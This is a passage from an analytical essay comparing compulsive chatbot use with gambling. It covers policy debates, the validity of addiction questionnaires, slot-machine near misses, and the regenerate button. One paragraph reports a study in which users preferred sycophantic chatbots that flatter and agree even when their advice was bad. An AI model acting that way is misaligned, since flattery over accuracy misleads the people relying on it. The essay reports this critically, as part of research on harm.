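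The other reply is that causation could run both ways, if lonely people turn to chatbots and then find it harder to talk to other people. JCOTS describes an experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from a chatbot made later conversations with humans feel more effortful and real-world social life less satisfying. Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots, earlier loneliness can't easily explain the difference. The experiment supports the second step, but it doesn't show that people went on to use the chatbot compulsively. There are few longer studies, although researchers at OpenAI and MIT have run a four-week randomised trial.

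### Leaving the choice to users and parents

The argument from choice has a long history in gambling. In 2004, Alexander Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published the Reno model, the best-known statement of responsible gambling. Its two basic principles are that the decision to gamble belongs to the individual, and that the individual must have the chance to be informed to make it properly.

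Schüll took her account of how addiction develops from Shaffer, so people can share a theory of addiction and still disagree about policy. Blaszczynski is associated with both the Reno model and the critique of over-diagnosis. Blaszczynski (2015) supported Billieux and colleagues in a published commentary, and he was also the co-author Griffiths had in mind. But the two positions are separate, because someone can think that psychologists diagnose too many addictions and still want governments to slow the machines down.

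ITIF makes a similar case for chatbots, with parents as the informed decision-makers. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) calls for better parental controls and customisation instead of bans. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes government time limits and mandatory break reminders. It argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another, that parents know their own children, and that children can get round a limit by opening a second account. ITIF welcomed action on virtual rewards in 2025, but it now prefers parental controls to Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards for engagement.

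The 2026 paper also rejects the word "addiction", mainly because chatbots, unlike cigarettes and alcohol, contain no harmful chemical and research hasn't linked them to harms of similar size. But gambling machines don't contain a harmful chemical either, so this contrast doesn't weaken the comparison with gambling.

The Reno model relies on informed choice, but ITIF says that most users ignore warning labels and that many don't understand them. If so, people need to be informed some other way. ITIF proposes lessons in digital literacy, but these will mostly miss the adults who already use chatbots. Parental controls don't help adults either. For children, JCOTS objects that the controls leave parents to manage different settings on many products, and some people it consulted said that certain features don't work well for parents.

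ITIF also relies on what users prefer. It cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree with them, even when the advice was bad. That shows what people like while they are chatting. Mollie liked the machine zone too, but compulsive use means acting against an earlier decision, such as chatting at three in the morning after deciding at dinner not to. Researchers at Fudan University question whether regulators can keep assuming a rational user if companions can steadily wear down people's ability to decide. Whether companions can do this needs evidence, but for anyone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app, respecting their choice might well mean helping them stick to their decision to delete it.

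Critics of responsible gambling also object to its funding. Gambling companies have paid for research in this tradition, sometimes through charities, and critics argue that the money steered researchers towards information and voluntary limits and away from the machines. Griffiths discloses funding from one such charity, which depends on industry donations, and consultancy work for gaming companies. Defenders usually reply that readers should judge a study by its methods, and that researchers need companies' cooperation to study real players. Griffiths's case gives this defence some support, since he argued for a broader concept of addiction than his opponents did. But a funder can shape a field without changing any results, by choosing which questions to pay for, and checking studies one by one wouldn't reveal this influence.

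### The Virginia report

JCOTS published its report in August 2026, after the legislature referred two chatbot bills to it for study. The report concludes that there is little scientific evidence of a general causal link between design features and emotional harm. The products are new and keep changing, the samples are small, and the software's effects are hard to separate from those of a person's circumstances. One study the report cites covers more than 390,000 messages, but from only 19 users, all of whom reported severe psychological harm. The same feature can also help or hurt, since a follow-up question may teach someone to use a chatbot well or draw them into a conversation that lasts for hours.

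JCOTS nevertheless treats design that maximises engagement as a policy concern and recommends legislation. It argues from the experience of social media, where companies' voluntary measures largely failed and harm accumulated while governments waited for conclusive studies. Companies also held the data that researchers needed. JCOTS therefore wants laws that prevent extreme harm, target design features, require companies to disclose more, and are reviewed after they take effect.

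This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it supports the gambling comparison less than it may appear to. The harms that make waiting look risky are suicides, delusions and violence. In one study that JCOTS cites, companion chatbots responded appropriately to simulated adolescent mental health emergencies only 22% of the time, compared with over 80% for general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot that handles a crisis badly is dangerous even to someone who uses it once. A legislator could act on that evidence without deciding whether chatbots cause compulsive use.

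### Where the two views disagree about facts

Some of the dispute is about how much governments should interfere, which no experiment will settle. The rest turns on questions that researchers could answer:

- Does changing a feature change how often people fail to stop when they meant to? If the cause lies in users' lives, neutral goodbyes or slower replies should make little difference.
- Which comes first, the distress or the heavy use? Researchers would have to measure people's loneliness before they take up a chatbot and follow them for months afterwards.
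- Does compulsive use fade when a person's circumstances improve, even though the product stays the same?
- How many heavy users turn out, in a clinical interview, to have lost control and to be worse off for it? The sceptics expect far fewer than the questionnaires suggest.
- What do users think of the time they spent when they look back a week later? Regret among people who had enjoyed every conversation would count against taking their preferences at face value.
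- Do parents use the controls that companies give them, and do their children's habits change when they do?

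## Can questionnaires tell compulsive use from heavy use?

The sceptics suspect that questionnaires overcount compulsive users. Gambling researchers had the same problem with their first widely used questionnaire, the South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS), and have argued about how to count problem gamblers ever since.

### From symptoms to a score

Henry Lesieur and Sheila Blume published the South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS) in 1987. It has 20 scored items, and a score of five or more marks a "probable pathological gambler". Nine of the items concern where the person got money to gamble or pay gambling debts, such as a spouse, a credit card or a loan shark. Lesieur and Blume developed the SOGS with hospital patients, members of Gamblers Anonymous, students and hospital staff. Serious gambling problems were much more common in this group than in the general population. In 2002, the psychologist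 Randy Stinchfield compared the SOGS with the diagnostic criteria of the time and found that it overestimated the number of pathological gamblers in the general population.

This can happen even with a questionnaire that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a questionnaire detects 95% of people who have a disorder and wrongly flags 1% of people who don't. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have the disorder, it flags 475 people correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 have the disorder, it flags 95 correctly and 99 wrongly, so more than half of the people it flags don't have the disorder. The problem gets worse as the disorder gets rarer, and nobody knows how rare compulsive chatbot use is.

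Clinicians diagnose gambling disorder with the DSM-5, which requires at least four of nine criteria within twelve months. The person:

- needs to bet increasing amounts to get the same excitement
- is restless or irritable when trying to cut down or stop
- has repeatedly failed to control, cut down or stop gambling
- is preoccupied with gambling
- often gambles when distressed
- returns another day to win back losses
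- lies to hide the extent of the gambling
- has put at risk or lost a relationship, job or opportunity because of it
- relies on others for money to relieve a desperate financial situation.

As with the manual's gaming criteria, a person could meet enough of these nine criteria without having lost control. But the manual also requires that the gambling cause significant impairment or distress, which excludes someone who is absorbed in gambling but content and solvent. Researchers who turn the criteria into yes-or-no questions and count the yeses may include that person unless they ask about impairment separately.

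The PGSI's developers designed it for surveys of the general population and tested it on more than 3,000 Canadians. Bennett, Spencer and colleagues print all nine questions in *Gambling behaviour*. The questions cover the past twelve months, and the standard answers are "never" (0 points), "sometimes" (1), "most of the time" (2) and "almost always" (3). A total of 1 or 2 indicates low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling.

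Dan, an invented player of online slots, answers "most of the time" to three questions, about betting more than he can afford to lose, going back another day to win back losses, and feeling guilty. He answers "sometimes" to three more, about feeling that he might have a problem, having health problems such as stress, and having financial problems. He has never needed larger bets for the same excitement, borrowed money to gamble or been criticised for gambling. His score is 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9, which counts as problem gambling. If he were embarrassed and changed two of his answers from "most of the time" to "sometimes", he would score 7 and move into the moderate-risk group.

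None of the PGSI's nine questions asks how often or how long Dan plays, and Bennett and colleagues point out that heavy gamblers can score 0. The PGSI therefore separates heavy gambling from harmful gambling better than a questionnaire that gives points for enthusiasm. But it also doesn't ask about failed attempts to stop. Dan could score 9 without ever having tried to stop, so the PGSI measures harm more directly than it measures compulsion.

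Some evidence from outside the questionnaire suggests that high scores indicate real problems. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, 47.3% of gamblers who scored 8 or more had sought support for their gambling, compared with 0.8% of those who scored 0. Bennett and colleagues found scores of 3 or more in 5.1% of adults with serious problem debt and 1.2% of other adults. But only 35% of those who scored 3 or more thought they had ever had a gambling problem. Some of the others may have been in denial and some may have had no problem, and it would take interviews to tell them apart.

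### Why British surveys disagree

British surveys use the same nine questions and the same cut-off, but their estimates of problem gambling differ by a factor of six.

| Survey | How people answer | Score of 1 or more | Score of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, England, 2023/4 | Privately, as part of an interview | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Health Survey for England, 2024 | Self-completion section | 5% | Under 1% |
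| Gambling Survey for Great Britain, 2025 | Online or by post | 13.7% | 2.4% |

The lowest figures come from Bennett and colleagues, and the middle row comes from the Health Survey for England's *Adults' health-related behaviours*. In a 2024 YouGov survey for the charity GambleAware, the share scoring 1 or more was even higher, at 16%.

The Gambling Commission estimates that 2.4% of adults is about 1.3 million people, whereas 0.4% would be around 220,000. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) puts the number of problem gamblers at between 1.0 and 1.5 million. That range matches almost exactly the sampling error around the Commission's figure (1.9% to 2.8%). Sampling error reflects only chance in who was picked, so the committee's range leaves out the much larger disagreement between surveys.

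Differences in wording explain very little of the gap between the surveys. The psychiatric survey offered "often" and "always" as answers instead of the standard "most of the time" and "almost always", but Bennett and colleagues estimate that this lowered the share scoring 8 or more by only about 0.06 percentage points. Two other explanations are more important. People may play down their gambling when an interviewer is involved, which would make the older surveys' estimates too low. Or gamblers may be more likely than others to accept an invitation to a survey about gambling, which would make the Commission's estimate too high.

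Professor Sturgis, who reviewed the Gambling Commission's survey, warned of a "non-negligible risk" that it substantially overstated gambling harm, in a passage quoted by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the statistics watchdog. The Commission then paid the National Centre for Social Research and the London School of Economics to run an experiment. They concluded that a good part of the gap came from interviewers biasing scores downwards. The Commission therefore added no new warning about overestimation, as its *Further response to Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) assessment* (2026) explains. But in November 2026 the watchdog told it to explain the bias more clearly (Tupikova, 2026, *OSR Tells Gambling Commission to Flag GSGB Survey Bias*). The Commission's release of 3 December did say that the survey may overestimate how many people gamble (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission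 GSGB*).

Heather Wardle, who works on the survey, argued in a piece for the Gambling Commission that the debate had neglected whether different surveys find the same patterns. They often do. In both the Commission's survey and the psychiatric survey, men are about twice as likely as women to have high scores, and younger adults score higher than older ones. But the Commission found problem gambling in 4.5% of adults in the most deprived parts of England and 1.2% in the least deprived, while in the psychiatric survey the share of adults scoring 3 or more did not differ significantly by deprivation.

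Researchers who estimate rates of chatbot addiction face the same difficulties with fewer resources. The Gambling Commission starts from a random sample of addresses, whereas chatbot researchers often recruit students or online volunteers. A survey advertised as being about AI addiction may attract people who worry they are addicted. Users may also hide an attachment to a companion chatbot from an interviewer but admit it online. The rate among users will also be higher than the rate among all adults, just as the Commission's figure rises from 2.4% to 4.0% when it counts only people who gambled in the past year. Comparisons within one survey, such as between companion and assistant users, are more reliable than the overall rate, though they can still mislead if some groups answer more frankly than others.

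### Which PGSI questions work for chatbots

The simplest way to adapt the PGSI is to replace "gambling" with "using a chatbot". This works for only some of the questions.

| PGSI question, in short | Does it transfer? | Problem or possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bet more than you could afford to lose | Needs rewording | "Used a chatbot when you could not afford the time, because of work, sleep or other people" |
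| Needed larger bets for the same excitement | No | There is no bet. Asking about longer use would catch people whose interest is growing harmlessly |
| Went back another day to win back losses | No | There is nothing to win back |
| Borrowed or sold something to get money to gamble | No | Could apply only to apps that sell messages or images |
| Felt you might have a problem | Yes | News coverage of AI addiction could affect the answers |
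| Others criticised you or said you had a problem | Yes | Some people disapprove of AI partners however little time they take up |
| Felt guilty about how you gamble or what happens | Needs rewording | Ask about guilt over time or neglect, since a student may feel guilty about having a chatbot write an essay |
| Health problems, including stress or anxiety | Yes | Lost sleep would be a useful example to add |
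| Financial problems for you or your household | Needs rewording | "Problems at work, in your studies or at home" |

Without the three questions that fail, the highest possible score falls from 27 to 18, and the cut-off of 8 is no longer valid. Scaling it down in proportion would give 5.3, but this assumes that the lost questions behave like the others. Chasing losses is a distinctive part of gambling problems, and nobody has shown that questions about guilt or criticism can replace a question about it.

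The adapted version also needs a question, missing from the PGSI, about how often the person has tried and failed to stop or cut down. That makes seven questions and a maximum score of 21. Ruth, the translator, would probably have scored 0 when she used the chatbot heavily but only for work. In the autumn, after the update, she might have scored 1 for stress. By winter, she might score 13: 3 each for lost time and failed attempts to stop, 2 each for guilt, trouble at work and feeling that she has a problem, and 1 for her health. If she answered honestly, the questions would distinguish her heavy use from her compulsive use. Her emotional dependence in the autumn would barely raise her score, so it needs a separate measure.

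Besides the PGSI, the Gambling Commission's survey asks whether gambling has led to severe consequences such as a relationship breakdown, losing something of significant financial value, violence or crime. In 2025, 2.7% of past-year gamblers reported at least one. A chatbot survey could similarly ask about a lost job, a failed course or the end of a relationship. People might still wrongly blame the chatbot, but researchers could check whether the event had happened, which they can't do with a feeling of guilt.

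### The chatbot scales

Researchers have mostly written new questionnaires instead of adapting the PGSI. Some draw on the general criteria for addiction that critics say turn everyday behaviour into illness. Four of the new scales show how researchers usually test such questionnaires.

*Development and validation of the Conversational AI Dependence Scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) based its questions on interviews with Chinese students and theories of problematic internet use. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) aimed to measure emotional dependence separately from time spent and from use for tasks. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) translated a scale that Yu and colleagues developed in 2024. *Development and Validation of the AI Addiction Scale (AIAS-10)* (Kasap and Babayiğit, 2026)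 surveyed people in Türkiye, mostly students of English, teachers and academics.

| Scale | Participants | Questions and factors | Reliability | What scores were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | Chinese college students | 20 questions; uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impacts | Described as good | Psychological problems and well-being |
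| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | 5,855 | 5 questions; one factor | Described as strong | No outside measure in the abstract |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, Turkish version | 301 adults | 11 questions; one factor | Alpha 0.91 | An AI dependence questionnaire |
| AIAS-10 | 267 users | 10 questions; compulsive use with cognitive dependence, impairment with emotional attachment | Alpha 0.87 or 0.728 | Age and occupation |

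A factor is a group of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, shows how consistently the answers go together, and researchers normally want at least 0.7. If the questions have similar spreads of answers, it is approximately

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.40 give an alpha of 0.87.

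A scale can form a single factor and have a high Cronbach's alpha without measuring compulsion. Ten differently worded questions about how many hours you spend with a chatbot would probably do both, but they would measure heavy use.

The AIAS-10 has problems even on these terms. Kasap and Babayiğit report its alpha as 0.87 in one place and 0.728 in another. By the formula, the lower figure implies an average correlation of only 0.21, about half that implied by the higher one. Their table of individual questions implies an average total score of about 34, yet every age and occupational group they compare averages above 36. These figures cannot all describe the same set of scores. Students scored higher than professionals. Kasap and Babayiğit take this as support for the scale, but students may have more use for AI in their work.

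Tiring and İslamoğlu's results are weak in a different way. A single-factor model fit the answers poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.819, while researchers usually want at least 0.90, and its root mean square error of approximation was 0.178, which should be below about 0.08. They still call the scale valid. Four in five participants put their ChatGPT use at zero or one hour, and only 26 of the 301 reported three hours or more. A sample with so few heavy users can't show whether the scale separates those who have lost control from those who are fine.

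The emotional dependence scale has by far the largest sample of the four. Wei and colleagues used one part of the sample to find the factor and another to confirm it, and they found that the scale worked similarly across sexes and school stages. This is good evidence that the five questions measure the same thing. But a high score does not indicate compulsive use, because people can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot without using it compulsively.

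Chen and colleagues provide the most evidence about harm. In their survey, higher dependence scores predicted more negative psychological outcomes and lower well-being. Withdrawal and negative impacts were more closely linked to maladjustment than the other factors were, which makes it harder to use the total score as a measure of lost control. Chen and colleagues also describe dependence among students as "relatively high", but without a validated cut-off, it is hard to say what counts as high.

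A scale can also be consistent without tracking distress. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* tested the Spanish version of another dependence scale, which had high internal consistency and a single factor. Scores had no significant association with depression, and a small association with anxiety disappeared after the researchers adjusted for students' social and academic circumstances. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence of harm, though the scale may still measure compulsive use, since people can use a chatbot compulsively without being anxious or depressed.

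Questions meant to detect compulsive use are often worded so that people without a compulsion could agree with them. *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates* uses a scale meant to measure compulsive reliance rather than frequent use, but one sample item is about being accustomed to depending on AI tools for academic tasks. Ruth could have agreed with an equivalent statement about translation when her use was only helping her. A sample item in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning*, a study of 1,869 students, is about becoming frustrated or irritable when unable to use generative AI. Anyone might feel that way if their tools failed the night before a deadline. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* includes a much better item, about having tried and failed to reduce the time spent on AI. But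 the scale adds the answer to others, including one about anxiety when AI is unavailable, so people with the same total may differ in whether they have lost control.

The most convincing checks would use evidence from outside the survey, but most of the comparisons above rely on what the same person says in the same survey. Tiring and İslamoğlu compared one questionnaire with another that asks about much the same thing, so the two could agree closely and share the same faults. Chen and colleagues' scale and the AIAS-10 both include questions about impairment, but the answers count toward the score, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. Kasap and Babayiğit call for usage logs and for studies that follow people over time.

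Usage logs would correct errors in people's recall of how long they spent chatting. But logs alone would be a poor standard for validating a questionnaire on compulsive use, because a questionnaire whose scores closely matched recorded hours might be measuring only heavy use.

### A study that could set a cut-off

To set a cut-off, researchers would need to compare questionnaire scores with clinical interviews. They could invite a random sample of users from a company's records, using invitations that mention technology use in general so that worried users are no more likely to reply than others. The interviewers, who would not know anyone's score, would ask about failed attempts to stop and about consequences. With permission, they would check the answers against a partner's account, grades or work records.

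Interviewing everyone would be wasteful, since most people would have no problem. Suppose 10,000 users complete the questionnaire and 300 score above a proposed cut-off. Interviewers speak to all 300 and confirm compulsive use in 150. They also interview 485 of the 9,700 people below the cut-off, or one in 20, and find 2 cases, which suggests about 40 among all 9,700. The estimated total is therefore 190. The questionnaire flagged 79% of these cases, but half of the people it flagged did not have the problem. Reporting everyone above the cut-off as a case would give a rate of 3%, compared with the 1.9% estimated from the interviews. These estimates would be imprecise, because finding one case more or fewer below the cut-off would change the share flagged to 71% or 88%.

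The researchers would then need to repeat the comparison among heavy users only. A questionnaire can look accurate because it separates people who chat for five hours a day from people who chat for five minutes, yet be useless for distinguishing Ruth in spring from Ruth in winter. They should also report results separately for people who use chatbots mainly for company and mainly for tasks, because the same answer may mean different things in each group. Following everyone for six months would show whether high scorers went on to miss more deadlines or lose more sleep than low scorers who had used chatbots just as much. Testing a second sample would show whether the cut-off still worked for people whose answers had not been used to set it.

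The best cut-off also depends on what happens to people who score above it. If they receive a message offering advice, it may be acceptable for the questionnaire to be wrong about half of them. If the company restricts their accounts, that half would lose access to something that was doing them no harm.

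## Do chatbots have near misses or unpredictable rewards?

Questionnaires measure compulsive use through self-reports. Gambling researchers also study the machines themselves, and have run dozens of experiments on two of their structural characteristics, near misses and losses disguised as wins. An evaluator could look for the same characteristics in a chatbot, provided that chatbots have them and that they affect gamblers as people commonly assume.

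### How designers produce near misses

Some near misses happen by chance, but Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, explains how designers add more. A mechanical machine with three reels of 22 stops each has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible outcomes, so the jackpot has to come up at least once in 10,648 plays on average. Inge Telnaes patented a way around this limit in 1984. In his design, the machine uses a random number to pick a position on a longer "virtual reel" in software, and each virtual position corresponds to a stop on the physical reel. In one such game, the best symbol occupies 2 of the 64 virtual positions (3.1%) but 2 of the 22 physical stops (9.1%). A player who judges the odds by watching the reel turn will overestimate the symbol's chance of appearing about threefold. Telnaes wrote in the patent that designers could make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff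 than it actually has".

Virtual reels create extra near misses only when the designer gives many virtual positions to the blanks on either side of the jackpot symbol, a technique called clustering. On one reel with 72 equally likely virtual positions, one position puts the jackpot symbol on the payline, the line that determines whether the player wins. Five positions stop the reel at the blank just before the symbol, and another five at the blank just after it. In 72 spins, the symbol will on average land on the payline once and just above or below it ten times. If each of those blanks had only one position, the symbol would land next to the payline twice.

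### What Nevada banned

Nevada's Gaming Control Board approved virtual reels in 1983, after hearing from manufacturers. The president of Bally's Nevada distributor warned that the reels would mislead players, but said Bally would design such machines too if the board allowed them. Ray Pike, the lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, complained that "phantom" jackpot symbols next to the payline amounted to false advertising, but added that IGT would certainly want to offer them if its competitors could. By the end of the decade, a member of the Nevada Gaming Commission understood that nearly every machine in the state's casinos showed near misses of some kind.

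The commission did object to machines made by Universal, a Japanese company. These first determined whether a spin had lost. If it had, the software picked a losing combination from a table to display, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. The commission voted 4 to 1 against the feature, and Universal had to alter nearly 10% of Nevada's 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal's lawyer pointed out that its competitors did much the same above and below the payline, and argued that the difference was only one of degree.

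The best argument for treating the two differently came from Ed Allen, an official who tested machines for the state. He thought that a sophisticated player should be able to work out the odds by counting symbols on the payline. Suppose the jackpot needs three sevens, and each reel shows a seven on the payline once in 10 spins. If the reels are independent, a player can estimate the chance of a jackpot at 1 in 10 × 10 × 10, or 1 in 1,000. If the machine adds sevens to losing spins, each reel might show her one once in 5 spins, and she would conclude that the chance is 1 in 125, although it is still 1 in 1,000. Clustering doesn't affect her estimate, because the extra sevens never appear on the payline. But few players count symbols, and most can see the whole window, including the extra sevens.

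Nevada then rewrote its regulations to ban any "variable secondary decision" that affects the result a player sees, but it did not ban clustering. In 2007, Ontario's draft standards let jackpot symbols appear next to the payline up to 12 times as often as on it, while Australia and New Zealand prohibited displays that improperly suggest a near miss.

### Whether near misses prolong play

Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. He reasoned that two matching symbols often come before a win, so players learn to find them rewarding. Researchers have since looked for this effect in what players say, how quickly they play, how much they bet and how long they continue, and their results differ.

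Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, asked 40 volunteers to play a simplified machine with two reels. A third of spins were near misses, and a sixth were wins, which paid 50p. On some spins the volunteer chose the symbol needed to win, and on others the computer did. When volunteers had chosen the symbol, they rated near misses as less pleasant than other losses (t = −2.75) but said they wanted to continue more after them (t = 2.66). Both differences are moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. When the computer had chosen, near misses did not increase the wish to continue. In brain scans of 15 other people, near misses activated some of the same regions as wins.

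Palmer (2023), working with Mario Ferrari and Luke Clark, later ran four experiments with larger samples, in which people recruited online played a simulated three-reel machine. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Near misses again increased the wish to continue among 169 participants. In a group of 170, people started the next spin sooner after a near miss than after another loss, and in a group of 172 they raised their bets more. The speed experiment successfully repeated a 2013 finding (Palmer, 2022, *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*). The only surprise was that participants found near misses more pleasant than other losses, and a further 148 people gave the same result. These effects may still be small, because an experiment that compares each of about 170 people with themselves has a good chance of detecting a difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation.

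*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) challenges the evidence that near misses make people play for longer. It identifies problems in the two experiments most often cited as proof. In the first, by Cote and colleagues, a near miss came before every win during the first 48 spins. With 12 near misses and 9 wins, a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, so players had good reason to continue. In the second, Kassinove and Schare showed near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins and then stopped all wins. Players continued for an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins respectively, which led to the popular claim that near misses work best at about 30%. But the results varied greatly within each group, and the part of the experiment that measured persistence contained no near misses. Another team tried three times to reproduce such results and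 found an effect of near-miss frequency only once, when the most effective frequency was 66%.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with 296 students. Each play cost 5 cents, and one in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays the wins stopped without warning. Near misses replaced the wins for half the students, and "far misses", in which the last two of three symbols matched, replaced them for the other half. Only 178 students played long enough to reach this stage. The type of miss made no significant difference to how many more times they played (f = 0.11, p = 0.148). Tests with pigeons pecking for food were also inconclusive. In one version, eight birds averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 with far misses, and in another they averaged 678 and 573.

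This is weaker evidence against the effect than it sounds. The researchers planned the student experiment to detect an effect of f = 0.25, more than twice the size of the one they observed, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Their last experiment raises a bigger problem, which is that counting responses after rewards end seems to be a poor way of detecting even a signal that animals have clearly learned to associate with reward. They taught eight more pigeons that a coloured light meant food, and the birds pecked at that light almost exclusively. Yet once the food stopped, showing the light on 80% of trials instead of 20% didn't make the birds work for longer. Pisklak and colleagues use this to criticise the earlier positive studies, but it weakens their own negative results just as much. Willis (2019), *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*,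 the University of Alberta's announcement, suggested that the effect "may not exist at all", which goes further than the experiments justify.

Others have criticised how little the test resembled a slot machine. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (King-Parker and Sharman, 2026) repeats the objection that the test lacked features such as spinning reels and reels that stop one after another. The second point is unconvincing, because the symbols did appear one at a time, from left to right, 0.6 seconds apart.

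Much of the disagreement disappears if a near miss affects what people do in the next few seconds but not when they leave. *Scratch card near-miss outcomes increase the urge to gamble* (Stange and Dixon, 2020) found this pattern, in which near misses made people want to continue but didn't lead them to buy more cards. A real effect could even reduce the number of plays. A woman who brings $20 to a machine and leaves when it is gone will make fewer spins if near misses lead her to bet 50 cents a spin instead of 40, though she will lose money faster. An experimenter who counted her spins would conclude that near misses discourage gambling, but the size of her bets would support the opposite conclusion.

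A chatbot user has no such budget, so findings about faster play and larger bets are of little use here. The relevant findings are about whether gamblers want to continue and whether they do. Near misses reliably increase the desire to continue, but nobody has shown convincingly that they keep people playing.

### Losses disguised as wins

The evidence on losses disguised as wins concerns what players believe. In such a loss, a player might bet 5 credits on each of 15 lines, or 75 in total. If two of the lines pay a total of 30 credits, she has lost 45, but the machine plays the sounds and animations of a win.

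Betting on more lines makes it common for a slot machine to celebrate spins that pay less than the player bet, but it doesn't raise the overall return. King-Parker and Sharman describe a simulation of the slot machine game Money Storm in which 15.4% of spins paid something on a single line and 47.9% on 20 lines, while the return was 90.5% in both cases. On Lobstermania with 15 lines, three in five of the spins that the machine celebrates lose the player money.

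Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments and observational studies, of which 40 looked at near misses, 10 at losses disguised as wins and one at both. The sounds and images of a win seemed to make players overestimate their winnings after losses disguised as wins. Near misses affected players whether or not the machine added special feedback. The methods varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one estimate of the size of the effects, and only 11 studies, mostly Canadian, covered losses disguised as wins. In later work consistent with the review, Myles (2024) found that a brain signal associated with reward was stronger after a loss disguised as a win than after an obvious loss.

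If the celebration causes the mistake, a regulator can correct it without changing the odds by requiring the machine to stay quiet when the payout is less than the stake. A near miss is harder to remove because the symbols produce it.

### Regenerating a reply

The regenerate button is the closest thing in an ordinary chatbot to the button on a slot machine. The user repeats one small action and within seconds gets a new result, which varies by chance.

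A gambler who wins has more money to play with and at least as much reason to keep playing, whereas a chatbot user who gets a good answer usually has what she came for. If half of all replies are good enough, she will need two attempts on average, and only about 3% of requests will take more than five. The regenerate button can therefore lead to long sequences of attempts only when the chatbot is bad at the task or the task has no clear end. Role-play has no clear end because a user can like a scene and still want to see how else it might have gone.

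An evaluator should therefore separate two uses of the regenerate button, which a count of total presses would mix together. Ruth, the translator, might regenerate a sentence because the chatbot has misunderstood a legal term, which is ordinary correction. If she regenerates a reply she has already called lovely, and does so thirty times before bed, the behaviour looks more like gambling.

There is little evidence so far that regeneration encourages compulsive use. The Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues collected can't show whether people kept regenerating replies because the next one was unpredictable or because most of them were good. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some users four alternatives at once and others the same four, one per press. If suspense matters, the second group should ask for more alternatives than the first.

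### Replies of varying quality

Even without the button, some replies delight the user and others disappoint her, and she can't predict which she will get. Many people would call this variable-ratio reinforcement, and it does share the important property that reward depends on the number of actions rather than elapsed time, so sending more messages brings more good replies.

Chatbot replies vary unpredictably in quality, but so do conversations with friends, and most unpredictability doesn't lead to compulsive use. Players also can't change the odds of a spin, whereas chatbot users can usually get a better answer by asking a clearer question. To the extent that users can improve their results, they are practising a skill. The typical reply is also acceptable, while the typical spin pays nothing.

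The classic sign of such a schedule is that people persist after the rewards stop. This would rarely be seen in chatbot use because the rewards rarely stop. The nearest case is an update that makes a chatbot worse. If the theory is right, users who had been getting replies of uneven quality should keep trying for longer after the update than users who had been getting consistent ones. Emotional dependence also predicts that people will keep trying, so the comparison would have to be between users who were equally attached to the chatbot.

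A companion app could use a variable-ratio schedule in the strict sense, for example by sending a surprise picture after a random number of messages, averaging 20. The user can't influence when the picture arrives, the reward is separate from the conversation, and a designer chose the odds. Legislators probably have this kind of design in mind when they ban rewards at unpredictable intervals, and an evaluator can find it in the code. Uneven replies are harder to judge, because every language model produces them, even if nobody intended it.

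The 2025 experiment on goodbye messages showed that hinting at something more can keep someone in the chat for another minute or so. But the experiment varied what the chatbot said at the end, not how predictable its earlier replies were.

### Almost-right answers

When a chatbot writes a program that passes nine out of ten tests, or a poem that needs only a better last line, the result looks like a near miss and probably feels like one. The user has also chosen the prompt, as the volunteers in Clark and colleagues' experiment chose their symbol in the condition where near misses were motivating.

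The lack of money doesn't rule out comparing chatbots with gambling machines. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* measured reactions to near misses in Candy Crush, a puzzle game that people can play without betting money. Players found near misses more arousing than ordinary losses. But they paused about as long before the next round, 1.85 seconds after near misses and 1.92 seconds after ordinary losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

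Unlike a near miss on a slot machine, an almost-right chatbot answer usually gives the user some information. Pisklak and colleagues contrast slot machines with basketball, where a shot that hits the rim helps the player adjust the next one. Continuing after a near miss therefore makes sense in basketball but not at a slot machine. Clark and colleagues suggest that gambling may exploit a way of learning that evolved for skills like shooting a ball. Correcting a chatbot is often more like basketball, because the user can name the test that failed and ask for a fix.

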